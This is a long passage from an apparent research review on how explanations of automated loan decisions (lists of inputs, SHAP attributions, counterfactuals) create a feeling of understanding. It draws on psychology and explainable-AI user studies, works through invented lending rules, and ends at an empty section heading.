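People can think hard and write about a policy without finding out how little they know about how it works. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, asked people how well they understood political policies. Some participants then explained in detail how a policy works, while others listed reasons for their own position on it. Explaining the mechanism lowered people's ratings of their understanding, but listing reasons did not.

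Someone who favours a flat tax can list reasons such as simplicity and fairness without thinking about how it would affect government revenue. Each reason stands on its own, so she never reaches a step she can't fill in. To explain how the tax would work, she has to say how one step leads to the next, and she will probably get stuck at some point.

A list of inputs is structured like a list of reasons. "Debt-to-income ratio" and "assets" can appear together without the applicant having to consider what happens when they favor different decisions. The experiment therefore suggests why the feeling of understanding would persist once an applicant has it. It doesn't show how the feeling arises, because listing reasons did not raise participants' ratings. The participants also wrote their own reasons for their own views, whereas an applicant reads someone else's reasons for a decision she dislikes.

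Fernbach and colleagues are better known for their claim that explaining a policy makes people's views on it more moderate. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications and did not find this effect. Participants did report understanding the policies less after explaining them, and only this effect on felt understanding matters for input explanations. The results of Meyers and colleagues are a bigger worry here, since they suggest that people who explain a policy might lower their ratings of many other things too.

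### Understanding borrowed from other people

People may also feel that they understand something because somebody else does. Sloman and Rabb (2016) described made-up natural phenomena to participants, telling some that scientists understood the phenomena and others that scientists did not. Nobody received an explanation, but people rated their own understanding higher when they believed that scientists had one. Sloman and Rabb suggest that people don't clearly separate what they know from what others know. This is often harmless, since someone who needs to know why humans breathe oxygen can usually ask someone or look it up.

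Participants might have mistaken the short description of a phenomenon for an explanation of it, much as someone might mistake a list of inputs for an account of the process. According to Brown University (2016), Sloman and Rabb tested this in a fourth experiment with 257 people by shortening the descriptions and reminding readers that a description is not an explanation. The average rating was still higher when scientists understood the phenomenon (2.10) than when they did not (1.90). In another experiment, the difference didn't depend on whether people read that the phenomenon was hard or easy to grasp.

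The bank's applicants could also feel that they understand the process because someone at the bank presumably does, and the list might make this knowledge feel within reach. Sloman and Rabb found that the effect disappeared when the scientists kept their explanation secret. This fits with the lower ratings that Demirdag's participants gave when a bank agent's inputs were confidential.

However, the effect is probably too small to explain much of the difference the list made. Demirdag adapted the rating scale from Sloman and Rabb, so the numbers are roughly comparable, and 0.20 points is about a seventh of the 1.38 points that separated the list from no information. Participants in all versions of the loan scenario could also assume that the bank understood its own decision. The versions differed in how open the bank was, and a list of inputs is only a weak sign that the bank would explain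 the rest if asked. On the other hand, people knew almost nothing about the invented phenomena they rated, and borrowed understanding might have a larger effect when they already know a little.

The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests a related possibility, that people who trust an authority may mistake its shallow explanation for a deep one. A bank is an authority on its own decisions. The essay offers this idea as a conjecture about illusions in general, not as an experimental result.

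### Reasons without content

People may respond to being given a reason almost regardless of what the reason is. The classic evidence is a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, to which Demirdag compares the bank's list. An experimenter asked people at a photocopier whether she could go first. When she had five pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier.

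The empty reason made no difference when the request was larger. When she had twenty pages to copy, 24% of people agreed whether she gave no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when she said she was in a rush. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a familiar script when a request is a minor inconvenience and start listening to the reason when it is a larger one.

Study 4's participants were paid a small amount to imagine being refused a loan, and they lost nothing by skimming the list. They may have treated the refusal as a small matter, more like the five-page request. If so, the effect would be smaller among people who had really applied for a loan and needed the money, because they would be more likely to notice an empty explanation.

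In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) had 30 people use a prototype that recommended food with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. People trusted the system about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. But with only about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two. The result also concerns trust, and someone can trust a recommendation more without feeling that she knows where it came from.

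Some evidence from outside software suggests that nearly useless information can make people feel that they understand something better, or make them more confident. Zemla and Corral describe a study in which people rated their understanding of neuroscience findings higher when they saw pictures of brain activity than when they saw a bar graph with the same information. In another study, people who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane were more confident that they could land one themselves, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

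These results show that people can feel they know more without knowing correspondingly more. The bank's list had some use, but part of the increase in that feeling could still have come merely from being given reasons.

### Projecting one's own thinking

People may also feel that they understand a decision because they can imagine making it. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) argue in *The Human Black-Box* that people use their sense of how they would decide as a guide to how somebody else decides, which is called projection. People project more onto those who resemble them, so they should project more onto a judge than onto an algorithm.

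Three of their experiments, with about 400 people each, compared a human with an algorithm in a different kind of decision. The judge assessed whether a defendant would reoffend, the recruiter evaluated job applicants from video interviews, and the radiologist diagnosed disease from MRI scans. Some participants rated their understanding straight away. Others first had to explain how the human or the algorithm decides. These are the average ratings out of 7:

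| Decision-maker | Rated straight away | Rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm in the judge's place | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm in the recruiter's place | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm in the radiologist's place | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the decisions lowered people's ratings of their own understanding by 1.75 to 2.18 points for humans and by 0.56 to 1.21 points for algorithms. The gap between judge and algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19. For recruiters it shrank from 1.77 to 0.80, so people still felt that they understood recruiters better than algorithms after trying to explain both. Perhaps some of them had sat in on job interviews and did know more about how recruiters decide.

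Each average comes from a different group of about 100 people, so the effect of rating something twice doesn't arise here, but the broader problem that Meyers and colleagues raise still applies. Writing an explanation might make people more modest about anything, and if modest people tend to give ratings close to 3, ratings that start higher will also fall further. The drops alone therefore don't establish projection, and Bonezzi and colleagues ran further experiments to test it.

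In one of these, 400 people read that ordinary people find it either easy or very difficult to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. This changed how well participants thought they understood their own way of judging (3.98 in the "difficult" group, 4.53 in the "easy" group). They then rated how well they understood a judge or an algorithm. Ratings for the judge were also higher in the "easy" group (4.64, against 3.76), while ratings for the algorithm were nearly the same in both (3.99 and 3.96). People's ratings of how well they understood their own judging also correlated more strongly with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than with those for the algorithm (0.48).

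This is good evidence that people use themselves as a guide to how judges think, but it doesn't necessarily show that they are wrong to do so. Judges are people, so if ordinary people find a task easy, it is reasonable to infer that a judge's way of doing it is easy to understand.

The next experiment is harder to explain in this way, because it gave participants no new information. Another 400 people rated their understanding of how a radiologist or an algorithm diagnoses osteoarthritis, tried to explain the process, and then rated their understanding again. Some had first written about how they differed from the radiologist or the algorithm. After the explanation, ratings for the radiologist fell by 1.06 points without this exercise and by 0.36 points with it. The drop seems to have been smaller mainly because people who had thought about the differences gave lower ratings to begin with.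 The exercise made no reliable difference for the algorithm.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found much the same in medicine. People felt they understood decisions better when a human made them than when an algorithm did, partly because they overestimated how well they understood the human. Both groups of researchers therefore think this overestimate is part of why people distrust algorithms. Cadario and colleagues also found that brief interventions that made people feel they understood a medical algorithm better made them more willing to use it. These interventions are closer to the bank's list than anything in Bonezzi and colleagues' experiments, because they increased people's feeling of understanding by telling them something, whereas the experiments reduced it by making them explain.

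A list of inputs could easily produce a feeling of understanding through projection. An applicant who knows only that the bank refused her has little basis for imagining how it decided. Once she has the list, she can ask herself how she would judge someone with her debts and payment record, and assume that the bank did roughly the same. If she would have refused such a person too, the decision may seem obvious. But she would be relying on her own lending rule, which could be quite different from the bank's.

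But if projection were the main cause, the list should have raised felt understanding more for the bank agent than for the algorithm, because people project more onto other people. Demirdag reports no such difference. People may also project onto a bank's algorithm, perhaps because they assume someone like a bank agent designed it. The correlation of 0.48 is consistent with this, but it could also arise because some people give high ratings to everything.

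### Which causes apply to lists of inputs

None of the psychological experiments above both gave people a list of a decision's inputs and varied a proposed cause of their feeling of understanding. Demirdag varied the list but only one of the proposed causes. It did so by comparing the agent with the algorithm, a comparison that bears on projection and does not support it.

The tests of empty explanations come next closest, because they vary what an explanation contains. But the food recommender study measured trust rather than felt understanding, and waiting to use a photocopier is very different from applying for a loan. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that unopened explanations raised felt understanding, but those explanations involved no list.

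The rest is inference. Confusion between what something does and how it works seems the most plausible cause, because it would explain why four familiar, sensible inputs raise ratings for both agents and algorithms, but the evidence for it comes from students rating staplers and spray bottles. Borrowed understanding fits the effect of confidentiality but looks too weak to produce the whole increase. The research on reasons and mechanisms mostly explains why an applicant who has read the list wouldn't notice what it leaves out.

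## What does a list of inputs leave out?

Two banks could refuse an applicant and give her the same list of inputs, yet the change that would get her a loan at one bank could fail at the other.

### Two rules behind the same list

Suppose each bank turns the four inputs from Demirdag's loan scenario into scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores better for the applicant. Call the scores s for stability, d for low debt, a for assets and p for payment record. A low d therefore means heavy debts. The banks use different rules:

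- Rule A: approve the loan if 0.1s + 0.2d + 0.2a + 0.5p is at least 0.6.
- Rule B: approve the loan if d is at least 0.4 and p is at least 0.5.

The applicant has s = 0.8, d = 0.3, a = 0.5 and p = 0.6. Under rule A she scores 0.08 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.54, which is too low. She fails rule B because her d is below 0.4.

| Applicant's scores | Loan under rule A? | Loan under rule B? |
|---|---|---|
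| As they are now | No (0.54) | No |
| p raised from 0.6 to 0.8 | Yes (0.64) | No |
| d raised from 0.3 to 0.5 | No (0.58) | Yes |

The list doesn't help her decide whether to spend the next year paying every bill on time or to pay off some of her debts instead. The first may get her a loan from bank A but not from bank B, and the second could do the opposite.

The two rules are about equally strict, so she couldn't tell the banks apart by their approval rates either. If applicants' scores were spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, each rule would approve about 30% of applicants, but the rules would disagree on one applicant in six.

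Rule B ignores stability and assets, so bank B arguably shouldn't list them. The bank could make the list accurate by adding a tiny minimum for each, such as 0.01, and nearly every decision would stay the same.

Similarly, real models that are equally good can make the same decision about the same input but rely on different evidence. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this "decision-basis multiplicity."

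### What the list omits

Most obviously, a list of inputs omits the weights. Under rule A, payment record counts five times as much as stability, but the list gives them equal prominence. The list also omits the cut-offs. If bank A lowered its cut-off to 0.5, the applicant would get the loan with the same inputs and weights.

The list also doesn't show how the inputs interact. Under rule A, a perfect payment record would get her the loan even if her debt score fell to 0, but under rule B, no payment record can make up for heavy debts.

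Real models can be stranger than either rule. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) suggests that a model might learn to favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over people who have spent five or more. More debt might count against someone until her income rises, and then count in her favour. An applicant who reads "length of employment" can't tell whether hers was too short or too long.

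The list also leaves out how the bank measured or inferred each input. The debt score of 0.3 might come from the applicant's own form, a credit file or an estimate based on her spending, and any of these could be wrong. If her true payment score were 0.72 rather than 0.6, correcting it would reverse the refusal under rule A. Barocas and colleagues mention a sample form for US lenders that has separate entries for insufficient income and income the lender couldn't verify, but a list of inputs would show both as "income".

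Finally, the applicant doesn't learn where the rule came from. A manager may have chosen rule A's weights, or a program may have learned them from past loans. Knowing this wouldn't help her predict the decision, but it would help her judge whether the rule is fair, since a program trained on prejudiced loan officers' decisions could repeat their prejudices. The rule's origin also affects how long it will last. According to Barocas and colleagues, lenders routinely retrain credit models, for example because borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations.

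### Feature attribution and the average applicant

Feature attribution supplies some of what is missing. For a linear rule such as rule A, and if the inputs are independent of one another, the standard formula is:

attribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

Suppose all applicants average 0.6 on every input. The applicant's attributions are then +0.02 for stability, −0.06 for debt, −0.02 for assets and 0 for payment record. They add up to −0.06, the difference between her score of 0.54 and the average applicant's 0.60.

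The formula attributes none of the refusal to payment record, although this input has the largest weight and a modest improvement in it would reverse the decision. The formula measures how far the applicant differs from the average, and her payment record is average. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) calls the weight an input's "importance" and the attribution its "influence". Payment record has high importance under rule A but no influence on this applicant's score. Someone who reads "payment record: 0" could easily conclude that paying bills on time won't help.

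The result also depends on whose average the bank uses. Barocas and colleagues quote the official commentary on Regulation B, a US credit rule, which suggested two ways for lenders to find the main reasons for a refusal. A lender could compare the applicant with all applicants, or only with those who passed by a small margin. Suppose that the people who only just pass rule A tend to have good payment records and fairly heavy debts:

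| | Stability | Low debt | Assets | Payment record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Applicant | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average of all applicants | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Attribution against all applicants | +0.02 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Average of those who just passed | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| Attribution against those who just passed | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.06 |

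The main reason for the refusal is debt by one method and payment record by the other, although the applicant and the rule are the same. Both calculations are correct. As *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out, data of this kind rarely have a neutral reference point. An applicant who isn't told the reference group therefore can't interpret the attributions properly.

An input can also have a large attribution without changing the decision, because the attribution explains the score rather than the yes or no. Someone with a perfect payment record and 0.6 on everything else scores 0.80 under rule A. The extra 0.20 is all attributed to her payment record, but she would have got the loan with an average record too. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2020) makes this point more generally and argues for counterfactual explanations instead.

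### How SHAP extends the formula

The formula doesn't work for rule B, which has no weights. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed a method called SHAP that works for any model. SHAP adapts the Shapley value, which divides a payoff among the players of a cooperative game, by treating the inputs as the players.

SHAP starts from the average output over all applicants and then takes account of one applicant's inputs, one at a time. Each input gets the resulting change in the expected output. For a linear model with independent inputs, the order makes no difference and SHAP gives the formula above. For other models the order can matter, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

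φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the attribution for input i, M is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs already taken into account, and v(S) is the expected output given those inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i.

Rule B is simple enough to work out by hand. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and 80% of applicants pass the debt cut-off and 80% independently pass the payment cut-off, the average output is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Stability and assets never change the output, so only the order of the other two inputs matters.

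| Order | Change due to debt | Change due to payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.64 to 0 (−0.64) | 0 to 0 (none) |
| Payment record first | 0.80 to 0 (−0.80) | 0.64 to 0.80 (+0.16) |
| Average of both orders | −0.72 | +0.08 |

These numbers correctly identify debt as the main reason. But the applicant would get the same −0.72 whether her debt score was 0 or 0.39, so she can't tell how far she was from the cut-off. If the bank reports only the main reason, she also can't tell whether it used rule A or rule B. Debt is the main reason under both rules when the bank compares her with all applicants, but raising d to 0.5 would get her the loan only under rule B.

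SHAP also comes in several versions, which differ in how they treat the inputs not yet taken into account. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that these versions can give very different results, and that some give non-zero attributions to inputs the model never uses. For example, if people in one postcode tend to have heavy debts, learning an applicant's postcode changes her expected score even under a rule that ignores postcodes. By contrast, in examples from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), the only relevant input gets a SHAP score of 0. An attribution can therefore mislead someone even about which inputs mattered, which an accurate list would at least get right.

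### Impossibility theorems for attribution

One might hope that a better formula would solve these problems, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a whole family of methods has a similar weakness. Their theorem covers any method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the output for this person and the average output for the reference group.
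- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another popular method.

If a model f has only one input, completeness requires that input's attribution to equal f(x) minus the average of f. This number doesn't show whether f rises or falls near x. A bank could change an applicant's attribution by changing how it treats people very unlike her, because that would change the average, even if it treated everyone similar to her exactly as before.

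The theorem extends this to many inputs. If the class of possible models is rich enough, it contains a model for every combination of attribution value and behaviour near the applicant, such as "a better payment record raises the score" or "a better payment record lowers it". Bilodeau and colleagues show that neural networks of moderate size are rich enough. Without further assumptions about the model, someone who has only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than random guessing when deciding whether to raise or lower an input.

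The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. An applicant who knows that rule A is linear, and knows the averages, can divide debt's −0.06 by the difference between her debt and the average, −0.3, to get its weight, 0.2. She still can't work out the weight of payment record, because hers equals the average, and 0 = weight × 0 is true for every weight.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a worst-case theorem might matter little if the worst case rarely arose in real models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approvals, and checked whether attributions showed which way to change an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at how the model treats inputs similar to the person's sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images.

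These experiments used a rather crude test, which took a higher attribution as a sign that raising the input would raise the output. People do read SHAP values this way, but this reading fails even for rule A, where applying it to debt's −0.06 would imply that the applicant should borrow more. Some of the poor results may come from this reading rather than from the attributions, though the theorem holds however one reads them.

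Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model more directly, by changing the inputs many times and seeing what it does. In one of their examples, with ten inputs and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which a small change matters. A regulator with access to the model could run these tests, but an applicant couldn't.

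### Recent tests of attributions

Newer work also suggests that SHAP is better at showing how much an input matters than which way it pushes the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered 116 features inside a language model and measured the effects. For a linear model built on these features, SHAP values correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.256) but not with their direction (−0.054). The linear model's weights did correlate with direction (0.410). We would expect this from rule A, where debt has a positive weight but a negative attribution.

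Plotting SHAP values for many people doesn't always help. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give an example from a model that predicts heart disease. Among similar patients, the SHAP value for age rose with age, so a doctor would naturally think the predicted risk did too. But when the researchers changed one patient's age and nothing else, the predicted risk fell. The plot for age leaves out the attributions for other inputs, which can also depend on age. Such a plot is sure to match the model's behaviour only if the model is additive, meaning that each input contributes to the score separately.

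Attributions can also change when the decision doesn't. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that SHAP attributions depend on how the data represent an input, such as whether ages are exact or grouped into bands. In a follow-up, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), sorting a numerical input into bands changed only 0.8% to 5.8% of decisions but materially changed the SHAP attributions in a large majority of cases. The ranking of the inputs barely changed, however, so a bank that reported only the top reasons might avoid most of this problem.

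Correlated inputs are a bigger problem for rankings. If people with heavy debts also tend to have few assets, two equally accurate models could rely on different inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It also reports that the "most important feature" changed in 68% of 77 public datasets.

### What a counterfactual reveals and what it hides

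A counterfactual explanation does not require choosing an average, because it compares the applicant with the nearest point at which the decision would change. Under rule A, she could get the loan by raising p to 0.72, d to 0.6 or a to 0.8. Raising stability alone would not be enough, since even s = 1 would bring her only to 0.56. Under rule B, the only single change that works is raising d to 0.4. Counterfactuals can therefore distinguish the two rules even when both banks name debt as the main reason.

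But each counterfactual shows only one way to change the decision. If bank A mentions only her payment record, she won't learn that paying off debts would also work. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods provide one type of sufficient reason. She can therefore know that a change would be enough without knowing whether it is necessary.

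Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wrote that a counterfactual should ideally change as little as possible, but that several different ones are often more informative. Finding the smallest change requires a common scale for changes of different kinds. Barocas and colleagues point out that one lender might treat an extra $5,000 of income as equivalent to another year in the job, while another might use $10,000. The two could then give the same applicant different advice, and neither scale reflects which change would be easier for her.

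A counterfactual also leaves out which inputs have to stay the same. Suppose bank B advises the applicant to raise her debt score to 0.4, and she skips some bills to pay off her loans faster. If her payment score falls to 0.45, the bank will refuse her again, even though she followed its advice. Bank A's advice to raise p to 0.72 leaves no margin either. If she also changes jobs and her stability score drops from 0.8 to 0.7, she will score 0.59.

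Günther and colleagues describe how an applicant might fill gaps in an explanation with assumptions. A bank tells a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account that she would get a loan if she had $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years, assuming that being two years older won't matter and that having more than $14,000 won't hurt her chances. She may also assume that the bank would give people like her much the same advice.

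None of this has to be true. Günther and colleagues show that in one random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), working more hours than the counterfactual requires would turn the approval back into a refusal. They concede that a bank probably wouldn't use such an odd rule, but the applicant has no way to check.

Even a reliable counterfactual can stop being true when the bank changes its model. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on equally good models, counterfactuals from one model often fail on another. Wachter and colleagues have proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the suggested change gets the loan even if the model has changed. This would protect the applicant, but it wouldn't tell her anything more about the rule.

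### How many explanations would reveal the rule?

Several counterfactuals together can reveal much more than one. Under rule A, the three single changes that work are +0.12 for payment record, +0.3 for debt and +0.3 for assets. Each closes the same gap of 0.06 in the applicant's score. If she knows that the rule is linear, she can correctly work out that the weights of these inputs are in the ratio 5:2:2. Only the weight of stability remains unknown.

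Computer scientists study this as "model extraction", usually as an attack on a company's secrets. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) shows that a few well-chosen queries can recover a linear model exactly, and *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) covers models made of cut-offs, like rule B. Barocas and colleagues observe that explanations detailed enough to be useful may therefore also reveal a company's model.

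The applicant's calculation worked only because she knew what kind of rule to look for. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, show how much an explanation's usefulness depends on such knowledge. They start with all the rules a bank might be using that fit the applicant's result, then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, which they measure by how well its rules can fit random noise. Ruling out some rules isn't enough, because the remaining rules may still allow almost any pattern of decisions.

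By this standard, a counterfactual is uninformative if the bank could be using any smooth function, but becomes informative when there is a known limit on how steeply the function's output can change. SHAP is uninformative if the bank could be using any decision tree, but becomes informative when the tree is known to be shallow.

If applicants are right to assume that a better payment record never hurts, even a single counterfactual can be useful. An applicant who learns that raising p to 0.72 would be enough can then infer that 0.8 would also be enough.

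## Do people who feel that they understand do better when tested?

People who feel well informed by an explanation tend to interpret it somewhat better than people who don't, but they are often no better at noticing what it leaves out. Most of the evidence comes from people who saw feature attributions, counterfactuals or even a whole model. They knew more about the process than Demirdag's participants, who saw at most a list of inputs, so people with only a list would probably do worse on the same tests.

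### How to test understanding

Testing how well someone understands a decision rule requires questions with known answers. The made-up bank's points rule can supply them. An applicant starts with 50 points, gains 2 for each year in the job and half a point for each $1,000 of assets, and loses 1 for each percentage point of debt ratio and 10 for each missed payment. The cut-off is 30 points.

| Kind of test | Question | Answer |
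|---|---|---|
| Predict an output | "An applicant has 8 years in her job, a debt ratio of 40%, $30,000 in assets and no missed payments. Does she get the loan?" | Yes (41 points) |
| What if | "Would she still get it with two missed payments?" | No (21 points) |
| Rank the inputs | "Which would cost her more, one missed payment or five more percentage points of debt?" | The missed payment (10 points against 5) |
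| Find an error | "The bank refused a man with 5 years in his job, a debt ratio of 20%, $10,000 in assets and one missed payment. Did it follow its rule?" | No (he has 35 points) |

Someone who had never seen the rule could get half of the yes-or-no questions right by tossing a coin, and probably more by assuming that debts are bad. So a score means little until we know what people would get by guessing or, better, without the explanation.

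In a more practical test, from *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people used explanations to pick the most accurate of three models. They also answered 13 questions about how well they understood, accepted and trusted the explanations. Researchers need both kinds of measure because neither can replace the other. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey of user studies found that results for trust, usability, understanding and performance often disagree.

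We can't tell from ratings alone whether an explanation worked. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated their understanding of charts about AI systems higher when a language model had added an explanation (estimated effect 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.43). We would expect higher ratings if the explanations taught people something, but also if they only made people feel informed.

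Tests can also mismeasure understanding. Someone may fail because she is bad at arithmetic or has misread the question. She may also understand an explanation perfectly but be unable to predict the next decision because the explanation doesn't contain enough information. It therefore matters whether a test measures understanding of the explanation or of the decision-maker.

### Predicting an AI's loan decisions

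Chromik and colleagues tested people's understanding of the decision-maker. Participants acted as private lenders on a website where people request loans, and an AI predicted how likely each borrower was to miss a payment. The AI was a random forest of 100 decision trees that used seven facts about each borrower, such as credit history and number of dependents.

Participants saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet. Red cells marked facts that raised the predicted risk and blue cells marked facts that lowered it, with stronger colours for larger SHAP values. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from the average of 32%. Participants could also load new requests or make up a borrower and see what the AI predicted.

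Forty people from a university mailing list did this on a video call with a moderator. Another 107 people, recruited online and nearly all with degrees, did it alone. The people working alone first spent up to five minutes looking at predictions without any explanations. Everyone rated their understanding of the AI several times on a 7-point scale, with these averages:

| When participants rated their understanding | With a moderator | Alone |
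|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | (no rating) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, people had to place a borrower in one of five risk bands, such as 0–20%, and in the other two they had to pick which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Someone who guessed every answer would get 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.87 right on average. People with a moderator averaged 2.85 and people working alone averaged 2.66, both only about one question better than guessing. If people either knew an answer or guessed, those with a moderator knew roughly 16% of the answers and those working alone knew roughly 13%.

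Participants don't seem to have noticed how badly they were doing. During the test, average ratings of their own understanding hardly changed among people working alone and rose slightly among those with a moderator. After seeing their results, 67% of the people working alone and 45% of those with a moderator lowered their ratings. By then, 72% and 63%, respectively, rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

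Writing an explanation made a clear difference only when a moderator was present. In that group, 48% of people lowered their ratings afterwards. Only 25% of the people working alone did so, and the drop in their average rating could be due to chance. The people working alone had explored the explanations for less than four minutes on average, compared with almost ten for the others, and were more confident in their predictions despite doing slightly worse. Chromik and colleagues suspect that they relied on quick impressions. But the two groups came from different places, so the moderator may not be the only reason for the difference.

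Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest what went wrong. All six realised that the inputs interact, but they often over- or underestimated how much. Some generalised from a few striking cases, concluding for example that self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk, and missed that another input also mattered. Others assumed that an input always pushes the risk in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when it didn't.

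People expected to do better than they did, but their original ratings were not necessarily too high. On this study's scale, a 4 means thinking that one understands the relative importance of the inputs, and a 7 means also knowing the exact effects of their values and how they interact. Someone who correctly believes that credit history matters most deserves a 4, but could easily place a borrower in the 41–60% band when the AI's prediction is 69%. On average, participants' answers were only a little more than one band off (1.07 bands with a moderator and 1.22 alone, compared with 1.7 for guessing). The results screen counted every near miss as a failure, so part of the final drop in ratings may be a reaction to strict marking.

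The same scale gives a 1 to someone who can name only the model's inputs and what it predicts. Demirdag labelled the numbers differently and asked only for a general level of understanding. Participants there averaged 4.53 after reading the bank's list, which would be far too high on the first scale, but they weren't claiming such specific understanding.

We also can't tell whether the explanations taught people anything, because nobody took the test without seeing them first. Among the people working alone, felt understanding rose from 4.33 to 4.75 after they saw the explanations, but part of that rise could come from having more time with the data. They finished the study with a lower rating than they had given before seeing any explanations.

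### Answering questions that an explanation leaves open

Another kind of test checks whether people can tell what an explanation doesn't contain. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people in the UK explanations of a model that predicts the risk of a chronic disease. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree. Both models were simple enough that the researchers could be sure the explanations were accurate.

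Each participant saw four explanations and judged two statements about each as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". Each explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, a bar chart of each input's overall importance shows whether glucose matters most, but not whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the predicted risk.

The table shows how many people answered correctly. The figures marked "about" are estimates from the regression coefficients.

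| Explanation | Statement it settled | Statement it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of how two inputs change one person's prediction | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of overall importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

For every explanation except the counterfactual, people did worse on the open statement than the 33% they would have got by picking one of the three answers at random. People who did well on the settled statements were not reliably better at recognising the open ones, so being good at reading explanations didn't stop people from overinterpreting them.

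Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On the settled statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong, for all four explanations. On the open statements, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than people who were right when the explanation was the importance chart or the model itself. For the other two explanations, confidence did not differ reliably between the two groups.

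Part of this may come from the format of the test. A person who never considers "cannot infer" and guesses between "true" and "false" will get about half of the settled statements right and none of the open ones. Many people probably assume that a survey question has an answer. Someone who picks "cannot infer" may also report low confidence because the answer feels like an admission of uncertainty. But a general reluctance to choose "cannot infer" wouldn't explain why people chose it correctly about twice as often for counterfactuals as for importance charts.

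Xuan and colleagues found that participants rated the two charts as easier to understand than the model itself or the counterfactual, even though a counterfactual is only a short sentence. Participants also read the charts more accurately, but they were more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them than from the counterfactual. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calls explanations that invite such conclusions "leaky", and measures both accuracy and perceived ease for two kinds of chart.

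People make the same mistake with SHAP values. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 546 people with degrees looked at explanations of predicted Boston house prices. When asked what would happen to the prediction if a particular input increased, 91% expected it to rise or fall. A SHAP value can't show whether the prediction would do either, just as the negative attribution for the applicant's debt score under rule A didn't mean that raising the score would hurt her.

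Collaris and colleagues think participants probably used common sense, for example that more crime makes houses cheaper. Such guesses are often right about a housing market, and the model may well have learned the same patterns. But the participants hadn't learned them from the explanation, and they would have been wrong about a model that had picked up some strange pattern.

### Comparing ratings with scores

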